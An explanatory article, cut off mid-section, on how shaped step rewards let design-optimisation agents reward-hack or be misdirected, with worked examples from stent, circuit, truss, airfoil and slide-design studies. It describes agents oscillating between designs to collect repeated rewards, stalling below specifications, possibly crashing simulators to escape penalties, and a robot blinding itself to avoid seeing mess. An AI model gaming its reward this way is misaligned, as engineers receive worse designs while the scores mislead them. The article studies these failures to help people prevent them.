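# Reward hacking from shaped step rewards in design-optimisation agents

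## How design search is set up as a sequence of rewarded steps

Engineering design optimisation is the search for the part, circuit or layout that does best on some measure, such as weight, cost or noise. A design agent is a program, often a trained neural network or a language model, that searches by proposing one change after another. A numerical score guides the agent, and people usually judge the design by the same score. But the agent may earn a high score through behaviour that does not improve the design, which is called reward hacking, or it may follow the score faithfully and arrive at a worse design than it could have found.

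### One design loop and its parts

An engineer wants to make the steel bracket that holds a pump to a wall as light as possible without it breaking. A program thins the back plate by half a millimetre. A finite-element simulation then divides the new shape into thousands of small pieces, calculates the forces in each, and finds the highest stress. A formula combines the mass and this stress into one number. The program reads the number and makes another change, perhaps adding a rib under the arm, and the process repeats until it has made thirty changes.

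Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, has a name for each part of this loop. The state is the bracket as it now stands, for instance a list of its dimensions. An action is one permitted change. The whole attempt, from the starting bracket to the thirtieth change, is an episode. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action given the state, and training adjusts that rule over many episodes. A step reward is a number that the agent receives after an action. The return adds up the rewards of an episode:

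G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 100 at the thirtieth change adds about 75 to the return. If γ is 0.9, it adds less than 5. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all reinforcement learning on language models uses γ = 1, so a late reward counts in full. For any γ, training pushes the policy towards a high expected return, and it pushes towards a good bracket only to the extent that better brackets earn higher returns.

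*Reinforcement learning to design near-perfect acoustic absorbers* (Novelli, Arnau and colleagues, 2026) gives a small, complete example. Its agent designs a Helmholtz resonator, a cavity with a narrow neck that absorbs sound near one frequency. The state consists of the length and radius of the neck and of the cavity. At each step the agent can raise or lower one of these four dimensions by 0.1 mm or do nothing, which makes nine possible actions. Training ran for 750 episodes, each starting from a random shape and lasting up to 2,000 steps. After each step the agent gains 5 points if the volume fell and loses 5 if it rose. It gains or loses 4 points in the same way for the resonance frequency and 6 for the reflected sound. If none of the three changes, it loses a point. The reward depends only on the direction of each change, so a large drop in volume earns the same 5 points as a small one.

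A state can be an image instead of a list of numbers. In *Learning to design without prior data* (2022), the agent builds a truss (a frame of straight bars), and the state is a colour picture of the truss so far.

### Small networks and language models

The policy in the resonator work is a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 512 units, that can do only this one task. Similar networks are common in analog circuit sizing, which means choosing component dimensions so that, for example, an amplifier reaches its target gain within its power limit. They need hundreds to thousands of simulations to train, according to *AnaFlow* (2025), and the trained network outputs values without an explanation.

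The newer kind of agent is a general language model with engineering tools. *A Multidisciplinary Design and Optimization (MDO) Agent Driven by Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that calls finite-element analysis and numerical optimisers as ready-made functions. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), Starostina, Hermann and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a magnesium stent to redesign. A stent is a mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The model could set about 1,650 values in the stent's CAD file, and software built, meshed and simulated every design it submitted. The model cut the chosen measure of strain by 32% within fifteen simulations, for $19 of model calls.

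In that work the score reached the model as text in a conversation. Rewards can also be used to train the model itself. In *TL-GRPO*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to size analog circuits, with a reward from a circuit simulator at every turn. Training changes the model's weights, while a score in the conversation changes only what the model reads before its next proposal, but a faulty score can do damage either way. Starostina and colleagues replayed part of the stent run with the strain figures shuffled among the stent's crowns, the bends in its zigzag struts. Over six designs, the agent then named 18 crowns that it expected to be the most strained. Fourteen were among the five that the shuffled figures showed as worst, and only one was among the five that really were. The test was small, with two continuations from each set of figures, but it strongly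 suggests that the agent was relying on the figures it was given.

### Why agents get a reward at every step

The simplest scheme gives a reward only at the end. *Improved Monte Carlo tree search formulation with multiple root nodes* (2023) does this for a truss whose bars get their thicknesses one group at a time. Every step before the last has a reward of zero. The final reward is also zero if the finished truss violates a stress or displacement limit. Otherwise, it is (α/W)², where W is the truss's weight and α is the weight it would have with every bar at its thinnest. A truss of twice that minimum weight gets 0.25. A reward given only at the end or on success is called sparse.

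Sparse rewards are easy to write down but slow to learn from, because the agent has to work out which of its steps helped. This is called the credit-assignment problem. Suppose the bracket comes out 8% lighter after thirty changes. Perhaps the rib and two of the thinning steps did all the good, and several others did harm that the rib made up for. The agent can't tell this from the final number, so it has to compare a great many episodes to find out.

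Li and colleagues show where it enters the arithmetic of GRPO, a common method for training language models. GRPO runs a group of attempts at the same task and gives each attempt i an advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

where Rᵢ is the attempt's reward. Training then makes everything in an attempt with a positive advantage more likely. If four attempts at the bracket score 2, 4, 4 and 6, the best has an advantage of about 1.4, and all thirty of its changes receive that same 1.4, including any that made the bracket heavier. If all four attempts break the stress limit and score zero, there is no difference between them to learn from at all.

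Rewards at most or all steps, called dense rewards, ease this by attaching a number to each change. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026) prefers them for exactly this reason, and so does *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), although the real goal there, finishing the last job as early as possible, would fit in a single reward at the end. Adding step rewards to an existing reward in order to speed up learning is reward shaping. (One variety, potential-based shaping, comes with a guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged, under conditions.)

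A laboratory task with the same structure shows what a shaped reward looks like. Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to turn a crystal in an X-ray beam until one of its symmetry axes lines up. After step t it receives

100 × (dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) / (d₀√t),

where dₜ is the angle still to go and d₀ the angle at the start. A crystal that starts 40 degrees off and gains 10 degrees on the first step earns 25 points. The same 10 degrees on the fourth step would earn 12.5, so there is a reason to hurry. Arrival within 50 steps earns another 100. The team found that this reward sped up learning.

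Yang and colleagues point out that dense step rewards take expertise to write accurately, and that each term added by shaping gives the policy one more thing to exploit. A sparse reward is harder to exploit because it gives the policy fewer things to target.

### Three layers between the engineer and the agent

The true objective is what the engineer wants from the finished design, whether or not anyone can compute it during the search. For the bracket, it is to hold this pump on this wall for years at the least weight. No program can evaluate that thirty times an afternoon, so the search uses a proxy, a computable score that stands in for it. The proxy may come from a simulator or from a surrogate model, a fast learned approximation of a simulator. The step rewards form a third layer, built on the proxy, that determines how much reward the agent receives, and when, as the proxy score changes.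 Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r\* for the true objective and r̃ for the proxy, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap.

Real projects often use several layers of proxies. For the stent, the true objective is how it behaves when a balloon expands it inside a patient. The first proxy is a detailed model of the whole deployment, including the crimping of the stent onto its balloon, and each run takes 17 to 39 hours. The second is a reduced model of the expansion alone, which takes about two hours. Its results are then reduced to a single number, a high percentile of the strains in the sixty crowns. The agent worked only with the reduced model and this number. A proxy can overstate an improvement even when most of it is real. When Starostina and colleagues ran one of the agent's earlier designs through the detailed model, with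 a different magnesium alloy, the improvement was 14%, compared with about 25% on the agent's score.

The resonator designs show how a proxy can become too inaccurate to rank designs as they improve. Novelli and colleagues trained their agent on a fast formula-based model, then checked three of the finished designs with finite-element calculations. The fast model predicted that they would reflect 0.4%, 0.08% and 0.004% of the sound energy. The finite-element results were 0.06%, 0.34% and 0.79%, which reverses the ranking. All three designs absorb more than 99% of the sound in either calculation, so the reversal did no harm, but by that stage any further reward for lower reflection was based on differences that the fast model could not resolve. A fourth design was 3D-printed and reflected 4.7% in an acoustic test tube, compared with the fast model's prediction of 0.002%.

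Each layer can fail while the other two are sound, as the bracket shows.

The design goal itself may be wrong. If an engineer asks for a bracket that carries 20 kg and the plant then installs a 30 kg pump, the agent's bracket can be excellent for the load requested but too weak for the pump, and no change to the rewards would have helped.

The proxy can also leave something out. The simulation applies a steady load, but the real pump vibrates, so the lightest bracket that passes the simulation cracks from fatigue within a month. The engineer could replace the step rewards with a single reward at the end and still get the same bracket.

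The step reward can be wrong even when the simulation is perfect. Suppose the agent earns a point whenever the bracket's mass falls and loses nothing when it rises. It can then alternate between thinning and thickening the plate for thirty steps, earn fifteen points, and return the bracket it started with.

The last two faults need different repairs, and rescoring the finished design can usually distinguish them. A high return with a poor final proxy score indicates a fault in how the steps are rewarded. If the proxy score is good but the design does poorly in a more detailed model or on a test bench, that indicates a bad proxy.

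### Reward hacking, over-optimisation and misdirection

Reward hacking means obtaining high reward through behaviour that does not serve the true objective, whether or not the agent intends it. The plate that alternately grows thinner and thicker is one example. A badly chosen measure can also lead to reward hacking. A stent shortens as it expands, and an engineer might limit the shortening as a percentage of its length. A 39 mm stent that loses 1.33 mm shortens by 3.4%. If the stent is 41 mm long, the same 1.33 mm is 3.2%, but the design is no better. Two of three single-call proposals from GPT-6 Astra did lengthen the stent, and Starostina and colleagues set their limit in millimetres for this reason.

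Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) did much to establish the term "reward hacking" in AI safety when they listed it among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described it as an "easy" solution that formally maximises the objective but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes and disables its own vision so that it won't find any. They treated objectives that can't practically be evaluated often as a separate problem, but design agents whose simulations run for a day or more tend to have both. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) later gave a narrower, formal definition, which Wang and colleagues summarise as optimising an imperfect proxy in a way that lowers expected performance on the true reward. The wider definition suits design search better, because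 an agent that cycles through the same changes may leave the design no worse than it was.

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the true objective stops improving, and it can happen without a learning agent. On the same stent, Starostina and colleagues ran Tosca, an industrial program that reshapes a part by moving points on its surface, to minimise peak stress on the movable surfaces. That stress kept falling, to 39% below its starting value. The separate strain score, which is closer to what the designers wanted, had improved by 10% at the third simulation, then lost part of that gain and did not recover. Strain had built up in fixed patches that Tosca's target did not cover.

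Misdirection occurs when a reward leads the agent to a worse design without the agent exploiting a flaw in the evaluation. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that dense shaping can do this by creating artificial local optima or biasing the policy towards inferior strategies. Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications*, listing "deceptive rewards" separately from reward hacking.

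Suppose the engineer adds a 5-point penalty for every step that ends with the bracket's stress over its limit, to keep the search among safe shapes. The best bracket has a window cut in the plate and a flange along each of the window's four edges, and its final score is 10 points higher than the solid plate's. But the agent has to cut the window first and then add the flanges one at a time, and the stress stays over the limit until the fourth flange is on. The agent would lose 20 points over four penalised steps to gain 10. It therefore keeps the solid plate, which is the better policy under these rewards, even though the simulator evaluated every shape correctly and the final score ranked the two brackets correctly.

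## How summed step rewards can favour a worse design

The bracket with the window scored lower than the solid plate because the agent lost 5 points for each of four unfinished shapes, which the engineer would never have used. An engineer uses one design from an episode, usually the best the agent found, and the earlier designs matter only as steps towards it. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards from all the steps, so an agent can earn more from a long run of decent designs than from an excellent one that arrives late.

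### Four ways to pay for the same ten steps

Suppose a simulator scores every design between 0 and 1, and the score measures exactly what the engineer wants. The agent starts from a design that scores 0.3 and makes ten changes. On path A, the first change lifts the score to 0.6 and the other nine leave it there. On path B, the agent takes the design apart and rebuilds it, so the score is 0.2 for the first five steps and 0.95 for the last five. Path C matches path B for eight steps, but the ninth change damages the design, and the score is 0.5 for the last two steps. The table gives the undiscounted return for each path under four kinds of reward.

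| What the agent receives | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current score, at every step | 6.0 | 5.75 | 4.85 |
| The change in score, at every step | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Any gain over the best score so far, at every step | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| The highest score of the episode, once at the end | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the reward at each step is the current design's score, path A totals 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 and path B totals 5 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.95 = 5.75. An agent that learns perfectly under this reward will choose path A and finish at 0.6 instead of 0.95, and better training makes it choose path A more reliably. The outcome also depends on episode length. If the engineer allowed an eleventh simulation, path A would total 6.6 and path B 6.7, so the agent would choose the better design. Choosing path A in the ten-step episode is a case of misdirection, since the simulator scored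 every design correctly and the agent exploited nothing.

If the reward is the change in score, the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, because each is added at its own step and subtracted at the next. The sum is therefore the final score minus the starting score, which is 0.30 for path A and 0.65 for path B. Rebuilding lowers path B's score by 0.1 at the first step, and the sixth step raises it by 0.75. The cancellation is complete only without discounting. If γ is 0.8, the 0.75 at the sixth step is worth about 0.25, so path B returns only 0.15, while path A still returns 0.30. Path A has the higher return when γ is below about 0.88.

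Wang and Hu (2024), in *A Mechanism-Driven Reinforcement Learning Framework for Shape Optimization of Airfoils*, pay their agent for changes. An airfoil is the cross-section of a wing, and the agent reshapes one to lower its drag D. Its basic reward at step t is Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ. Wang and Hu prove that an agent which maximises the undiscounted sum of these rewards, and whose shapes settle down to a limit, ends at a shape with the lowest possible drag. To encourage exploration they then add a payment for the level of drag as well:

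(Dₜ₋₁ − Dₜ) + λₜ(D₀ − Dₜ),

where D₀ is the drag at the start and the weight λₜ shrinks exponentially. A second theorem states that the extra payment leaves the end result unchanged. Both theorems assume an episode that never ends, in which the agent can always make the detour later, once λₜ has become negligible. Ten steps may not leave enough time. Put the scores of paths A and B into the same formula, with a weight that starts at 1 and halves at every step, and path A earns 0.90 to path B's 0.50. The level payments are largest at the start, which is when path B is rebuilding. In the airfoil experiments λₜ falls as training proceeds, together with the random noise in the agent's actions, so the level payment probably matters less to the policy that comes out at the end.

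Two other rules in the airfoil system discourage detours. If a change brings a penalty, the agent returns to the previous shape and tries the opposite change. If the accumulated reward falls to a set minimum, the episode ends. Both rules save flow simulations, which take a lot of computation, but path B begins with a loss, so they could cut it off before the sixth step. Wang and Hu did not test whether this happens. Their agent reduced the drag of a standard airfoil from 0.045 to about 0.02, where a limit on thickness prevented further reduction.

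### Paying for a new best

Path C shows how rewarding changes can favour a worse design. The agent reaches 0.95 at the sixth step and then damages the design, so its return is only 0.20, less than path A's. Most design programs save every design they evaluate, so the engineer would take the 0.95 design from path C. Ranking path A above path C would be right if the last design were the one that went into production.

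A reward for beating the best design so far handles this case. At each step it pays

max(0, sₜ − bₜ₋₁),

where sₜ is the new score and bₜ₋₁ is the highest score up to the step before, including the starting design's. The agent pays nothing while it rebuilds and loses nothing if it later spoils the design. Over the episode the payments add up to the highest score minus the starting score, so they rank the paths as a single payment of the maximum would. They also arrive at the steps that set a new record, which tells the agent a little more about what helped than one number at the end would. And an agent that alternates between two designs earns nothing after the first round.

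With this reward, the same change to the same design can earn different rewards, depending on the best score so far. Suppose the current design scores 0.5 and one step is left. A cautious change leads to 0.6 for certain, and a bold one leads to 0.95 with probability 0.1 and otherwise ruins the design. If the best score so far is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.1 for the cautious change and 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045 for the bold one. If the agent reached 0.9 earlier in the episode, the expected reward is zero for the cautious change and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for the bold one. The better action is different in each situation, but an agent that sees only the current design has to choose the same one in both. Its value estimates, the predictions of future reward that many algorithms rely on, will also average over both situations. Adding the best score to the state, as one extra number, removes the problem.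 The state should also include the number of steps left, since a rebuild that takes five steps is pointless when three remain.

### Stalling just below the specification

In many engineering tasks, the episode ends as soon as the design meets a specification. Rewarding the agent with the design's current score at every step then gives it a reason not to finish. Suppose a design just below specification scores 0.9, and meeting the specification earns a bonus of 5 and ends the episode. An agent that stays at 0.9 for all ten steps of an episode earns 9.0, while one that succeeds at the third step earns 0.9 + 0.9 + 5 = 6.8. For success at the third step to earn more, the bonus would have to exceed 7.2, or 25.2 in a thirty-step episode. Lengthening the episode to give the agent more chances therefore increases its incentive to stall.

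Rewards for analog circuit sizing commonly avoid this by staying at or below zero until the circuit succeeds. The clearest version comes from Cao, Benosman and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge-Based Automated Analog Circuit Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. At each step they compute

r = Σ min{(g − g\*) / (g + g\*), 0},

where g is the simulated value of one specification, g\* is its target, and the sum runs over all the specifications. Each term is a relative shortfall and cannot rise above zero. The agent receives r as long as r is negative. When r reaches zero, the circuit meets every target, the agent receives 10, and the episode ends.

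An amplifier with a gain of 270, a target of 300 and every other specification met receives a reward of −30/570, or about −0.053, at every step. Waiting for ten steps returns −0.53, while success at the third step returns 10 − 0.11 = 9.89. Most of the protection against waiting comes from the negative step reward. Even without the bonus of 10, success at the third step would return −0.11, which is still better than −0.53, because the penalties stop at success. The bonus becomes important when the circuit has to get worse before it gets better. If the agent needs five steps at −0.5 to reach the target, it loses 2.5 on the way, more than the 1.6 it would lose by staying at −0.053 for thirty steps, so only the bonus makes the detour worthwhile.

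This reasoning is based on the formula alone, as Cao and colleagues did not compare it with a positive reward. They give another reason for capping the reward at zero, which is to keep the agent from over-optimising parameters after the circuit has met its specifications. As a result, an amplifier that barely meets its targets gets the same reward as one that comfortably exceeds them. The scheme also relies on success being the only way to end an episode early. If a crashed simulation ended it too, an agent far from its targets could avoid further negative rewards by crashing the simulator.

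*AutoCkt* (Settaluri, Haj-Ali and colleagues, 2020) had used a similar reward two years earlier, with a small extra term for quantities to minimise, such as the current an amplifier draws. As printed, the formula gives the agent r when r is below −0.01 and 10 + r when r is at least 0.01, which leaves the values in between without a reward. The second threshold is probably missing a minus sign. The trained agent shows no sign of stalling. After training on 50 sets of targets, it met 963 of 1,000 new sets for a two-stage amplifier within its limit of 30 steps, while an agent that acted at random met 38.

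A circuit that works in the nominal simulation may fail when the chip is hot or the supply voltage sags. *RoSE-Opt* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore simulates each candidate in 16 combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature. The agent receives the average of the 16 shortfalls until the candidate passes in every combination, when it receives the reward of 10. This improves the proxy but leaves the reward scheme unchanged. Because the simulator runs the 16 cases as a batch, they take only 17% longer than a single case.

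### Training for the best attempt

Li and colleagues write the engineer's preference directly into their problem statement. For a language model that proposes a new set of circuit dimensions at each turn, they define the value of a whole attempt τ as

G(τ) = maxₜ R(aₜ),

where aₜ is the proposal at turn t and R is its score in the circuit simulator. The score is a geometric mean of how well the circuit meets each target, so one bad failure drags the whole score down. With three targets fully met and a fourth at 0.1, the score is 0.56, where an ordinary average would give 0.78.

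The maximum leaves open which turn deserves the credit, and ordinary GRPO credits all of them equally. Li and colleagues' method, TL-GRPO, compares single turns instead of whole attempts:

1. The model runs one complete attempt of up to five turns.
2. The program cuts the attempt at the start of each turn and keeps the conversation up to that point.
3. From each cut, the model generates eight alternative proposals, and the simulator scores them.
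4. Each proposal's advantage is its score relative to the other seven from the same cut.

With five turns and eight alternatives at each turn, this takes 40 scored turns, the same number as eight complete attempts under ordinary GRPO. The model's input is the whole conversation, so it includes every earlier score, including the best one.

The team trained TL-GRPO on eight circuit tasks and tested it on those eight plus four unseen ones, all operational amplifiers. Each method could run at most five simulations per problem, and its best score counted. On the eight training tasks, TL-GRPO averaged 0.97, compared with 0.85 for ordinary GRPO on whole attempts and 0.45 for the model before training. On the four unseen amplifiers, it averaged 0.35, compared with 0.18 for ordinary GRPO and 0.09 for the untrained model. More than half of the gain over ordinary GRPO on the unseen amplifiers comes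 from a single one, where ordinary GRPO scored 0.17 and TL-GRPO scored 0.58. On another of the four, TL-GRPO scored 0.20, while Bayesian optimisation, a conventional search method that needs no training, scored 0.36.

These gains are evidence for giving credit turn by turn, but not for using a maximum instead of a sum, because the ordinary GRPO in the comparison also used the highest score of each attempt as its reward. TL-GRPO does not quite train for the maximum, since each proposal's advantage depends only on that proposal's own score. Suppose the model can open with a safe proposal that scores 0.6, or with a test that scores 0.2 but reveals which transistor is limiting the gain, so that the next proposal reaches 0.95. The test leads to the higher maximum, but TL-GRPO favours the safe proposal because it compares scores at the first turn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their turn reward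 may undervalue such exploratory actions. The weakness is milder here than on path B, because each proposal is a complete set of dimensions and the model can jump to any design in one turn.

An episode with only one step has no step rewards to sum. In *Direct Shape Optimization Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Viquerat, Rabault and colleagues (2020) have a network output a complete two-dimensional shape at once. The reward is the shape's ratio of lift to drag, computed by a flow simulation. Because the team reports the best shape of the whole run, they could double every positive reward without changing which shape was best. With this doubling, the agent reached its final level after about 1,500 shapes instead of 3,000. The same doubling would be risky for an agent rewarded for the change in score at each step, because gains would count twice as much as losses.

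Even a one-step agent still maximises an average, its expected reward over all the shapes it might propose. An agent whose designs always score 0.6 has a higher average than one that scores 0.95 on a tenth of its proposals and 0.2 on the rest, for an average of 0.275. But an engineer who can test fifty proposals and keep the best should prefer the second agent, which has an over 99% chance of finding a design that scores 0.95.

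### Penalties and bonuses that pull the design off course

Even with a sound method of rewarding steps, the engineer must still choose what to reward. Some terms lower performance in order to meet another requirement. Viquerat and colleagues added a penalty to keep the area of their shape close to that of the cylinder they started from. The agent kept the area within about 1% of the cylinder's, but the ratio of lift to drag was roughly 30% lower than without the penalty. If the engineer needs that area, the reward is working as intended. It is harder to notice when a term that seems sensible makes good designs unreachable or poorly rewarded.

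Du, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Truss Design with Reinforcement Learning*, describe AutoTruss, which first searches for a variety of valid trusses and then trains an agent to refine them. In each episode the agent makes up to twenty adjustments, and at each one the program picks a joint for it to move or a bar for it to resize. If the result is valid, the agent receives

κ/M′² − κ/M²,

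where M is the truss's mass before the adjustment, M′ is the mass after it, and κ is a scaling constant. This pays for changes, so the sum favours the lightest final truss. But a layout that breaks a structural rule costs 50. In the search stage Du and colleagues typically set κ so that κ/M² stays below 10. If the refinement stage uses the same κ, no amount of weight saved in an episode can make up for one invalid layout.

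Suppose the agent could save a lot of weight by moving a joint inwards, but the move overloads a bar until the agent thickens it. The program may pick several other parts before that bar, and each of those steps leaves the layout invalid and adds another penalty of 50. An agent that maximises its return will leave the joint where it is, just as the bracket agent kept its solid plate.

That is an inference from the formula, as Du and colleagues did not vary the penalty, but they did test a related rule. AutoTruss normally ends an episode after five invalid layouts, and they compared this with ending it after the first. With the more tolerant rule, the trusses were 14% lighter on average in one load case and 0.3% lighter in the other, with three runs of each. The second difference is well within the variation between runs. Du and colleagues attribute the improvement to the extra exploration,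 which suggests that in the first load case some routes to good designs pass through invalid layouts, although the longer episodes alone may have helped. AutoTruss is also partly protected from its own penalty because it returns the lightest valid truss found at any point, even if the agent reached it by accident while exploring. It beat the best published designs by an average of 6.8% on the two-dimensional problems and by about 25% on the three-dimensional one, so the penalty can't have made the results too much worse.

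A reward given only at the end can also distort a design. In *Structural Design Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rochefort-Beaudoin, Vadean and colleagues (2024) trained agents to build a flat structure from eight bars between a support on one edge and a load on the opposite edge. They measured quality by compliance, which is lower for stiffer structures. After the eighth bar, the agent receives a reward of 1/ln(compliance), or zero if the structure uses too much material or doesn't connect the load to the support. The agents learned to lay bars along the whole length of the support, which uses material that could have made the structure stiffer. On 1,000 test problems, the best agent's structures were all connected, but their compliance was typically 54% higher than a conventional optimiser's.

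Rochefort-Beaudoin and colleagues write that the connectivity requirement "likely influenced" this habit, but they did not test this by training an agent without the requirement. The reward values support their explanation. A structure with a compliance of 20 earns 0.334 and one with a compliance of 30 earns 0.294, so losing a third of the stiffness reduces the reward by only 12%, while a missing connection reduces it to zero. An agent that is less than 88% sure of connecting the stiffer structure does better with the wasteful one. The material limit may have had a similar effect, since the best agent left 19% of its allowance unused on average, and exceeding the limit would also have reduced the reward to zero. Rochefort-Beaudoin and colleagues propose shrinking the reward gradually as the amount of material departs from the target.

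The same question comes up with AI models that write CAD code, the instructions from which design software builds a solid part. Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConCAD* that rewarding a model only for code that runs drives it towards trivial parts such as a simple cube. This is plausible, because any program that runs and produces a solid earns the full reward, whatever part the user asked for. Training therefore favours the programs least likely to fail, which are the shortest and simplest. But none of the experiments in *ConCAD* uses this reward alone, so the drift towards trivial parts remains a prediction.

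Zhai and colleagues measured a milder effect. Their model receives a picture of a part and writes the code for it. They score the generated solid on its overlap with the correct one, as a share of their combined volume, and on how many geometric relations it gets right, such as two holes sharing an axis. Before reinforcement learning, the overlap was 0.717. They then trained the model with different combinations of three rewards: one for code that runs, one for overlap, and one for code with the same features and constraints as the reference code.

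| Rewards in training | Overlap | Geometric relations |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Running and overlap | 0.700 | 0.897 |
| Running and code constraints | 0.654 | 0.908 |
| All three | 0.734 | 0.913 |

The reward for code constraints, without the one for overlap, made the relations slightly more accurate and the shapes clearly worse, as expected when a reward covers only part of what a good design needs. It is less obvious why training on overlap should lower the overlap. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to sparse feedback, because a program that doesn't run gives no information about its shape. Raising the weight of the code-constraint reward from 0.3 to 0.5 in the full combination lowered the overlap from 0.734 to 0.721, and even lowered the score for geometric relations, from 0.913 to 0.899.

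### Tuning rewards by trial and error

Zhai and colleagues say they set their weights empirically, which is how most people design rewards. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The usual procedure is to write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does, and adjust the numbers until the result is good enough.

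The team tested how well this works in a small game where the right answer is known. An agent moves around a square grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true goal is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not.

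In one set of experiments, Booth and colleagues drew on 5,196 such rewards and ranked them by how well agents trained on them performed on the true goal. When they changed the discount factor, the learning rate or the learning algorithm, the new rankings were largely uncorrelated with the old ones. A reward that worked well in one set-up could work poorly in another, which the team calls overfitting the reward to the set-up. An engineer who has tuned a design agent's reward with one algorithm may therefore need to tune it again after switching to another, even if the design task has not changed.

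They also asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could for this game, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward themselves. Of these, 68% overfitted their reward to their choice of algorithm or settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward that did not encode the task, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would behave quite differently from how the expert intended.

Booth and colleagues studied how the experts worked and traced part of the trouble to their tendency to grade each situation and action by itself, relative to the others. A learning algorithm adds these grades up. Suppose an expert gives 1 point for being fed, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both hungry and thirsty. These grades are sensible and in the right order. But if the food and water are six steps apart, an agent that gets thirsty after about ten fed steps must walk six steps to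 the water at −1 each and six steps back at 0.5 each. It earns 10 − 6 + 3 = 7 points in 22 steps, or about 0.32 per step. An agent that never eats, and instead stays at the water and keeps drinking, earns more, at close to 0.5 per step.

The experiment used a toy game, and its percentages may not carry over to engineers who write rewards for trusses or amplifiers. But the same mistake is behind path A, where 0.6 is a reasonable reward for a fair design, and ten such rewards add up to more than the better design can earn. The experts had only four numbers to choose and could run the whole game in a fraction of the time one stent simulation takes, so an engineer with a slow simulator gets far fewer rounds of trial and error. The experts mostly did not add up the rewards over complete episodes, but an engineer can still do this by hand for two or three, including one in which the design gets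 worse before it gets better.

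## Earning step rewards without improving the design

Path A was a poor choice, but it ended with a better design than it began with. Some agents collect step rewards without improving the design, like the one that alternately thinned and thickened the bracket's plate. They can do this when they can earn the same reward repeatedly and lose nothing by undoing the progress that earned it.

### Being paid twice for the same progress

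Suppose an agent's reward for each step is the increase in the design's score, or zero if the score falls. The initial design scores 0.3, and the episode lasts ten steps. One agent finds a change that raises the score to 0.8, reverses it, and keeps switching between the two designs. Five of its ten steps raise the score by 0.5 each, so it earns 2.5 in total but finishes with the initial design. Another agent raises the score to 0.95 in one step and keeps that design, earning 0.65. Training on this reward favours the first agent, and its advantage grows with the length of the episode. Over thirty steps, it would earn 7.5, while the second agent would still earn 0.65.

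A partial penalty for losses does not solve the problem. If the penalty is half of each fall in score, each round trip still earns 0.25, and five earn 1.25. The penalty also has to match the size of the fall. If the agent earns a point for any improvement and loses a point for any deterioration, it can raise the score from 0.3 to 0.6 in three small changes and drop back to 0.3 in one large one, gaining two points every four steps. Novelli and colleagues' resonator reward works this way, so it may allow such loops. The finished resonators absorbed nearly all the sound, though, which suggests that the agent didn't find one.

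An engineer can check for this fault before training by adding up the rewards for a sequence of changes that returns the design to an earlier state. If the sum is positive, the agent can repeat the sequence until the episode ends.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, according to the researchers' account quoted in University of Toronto lecture slides, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

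A bicycle ridden in circles moves closer to the goal for half of each lap, so the agent earns a reward every lap and loses nothing for moving away. If the agent gets a point for each metre gained and the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight there earns a total of 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres earns 60 points a lap, so the agent passes 1,000 on its seventeenth lap and can keep going. Randløv and Alstrøm later solved the task.

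### A slide designer that stopped making slides

A language model learning to design business presentations fell into a similar loop. In *Learning to Present*, Ananda Kumar and Arunachalam (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model fourteen tools, such as tools to search the web, write an outline, generate or edit a slide, review the deck and finish. The model calls one tool per turn, for at most 35 turns. The deck's quality, Q, is a weighted average of six scores between 0 and 1. Some come from simple checks, such as whether every slide has a title. For others, a language model rates how the slides look or tries to reconstruct the original brief from them.

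The step reward in the paper is

r = (Q after the action − Q before it) + bonus,

where the bonus is 0.01 for a successful action, 0.1 for successfully finishing the deck and −0.02 for a failed action. The quality term charges for losses at the same rate as it pays for gains, so going round in a loop earns nothing from it. The bonus has no such counterpart, which also puts this reward outside the guarantee for potential-based shaping that the paper claims for it.

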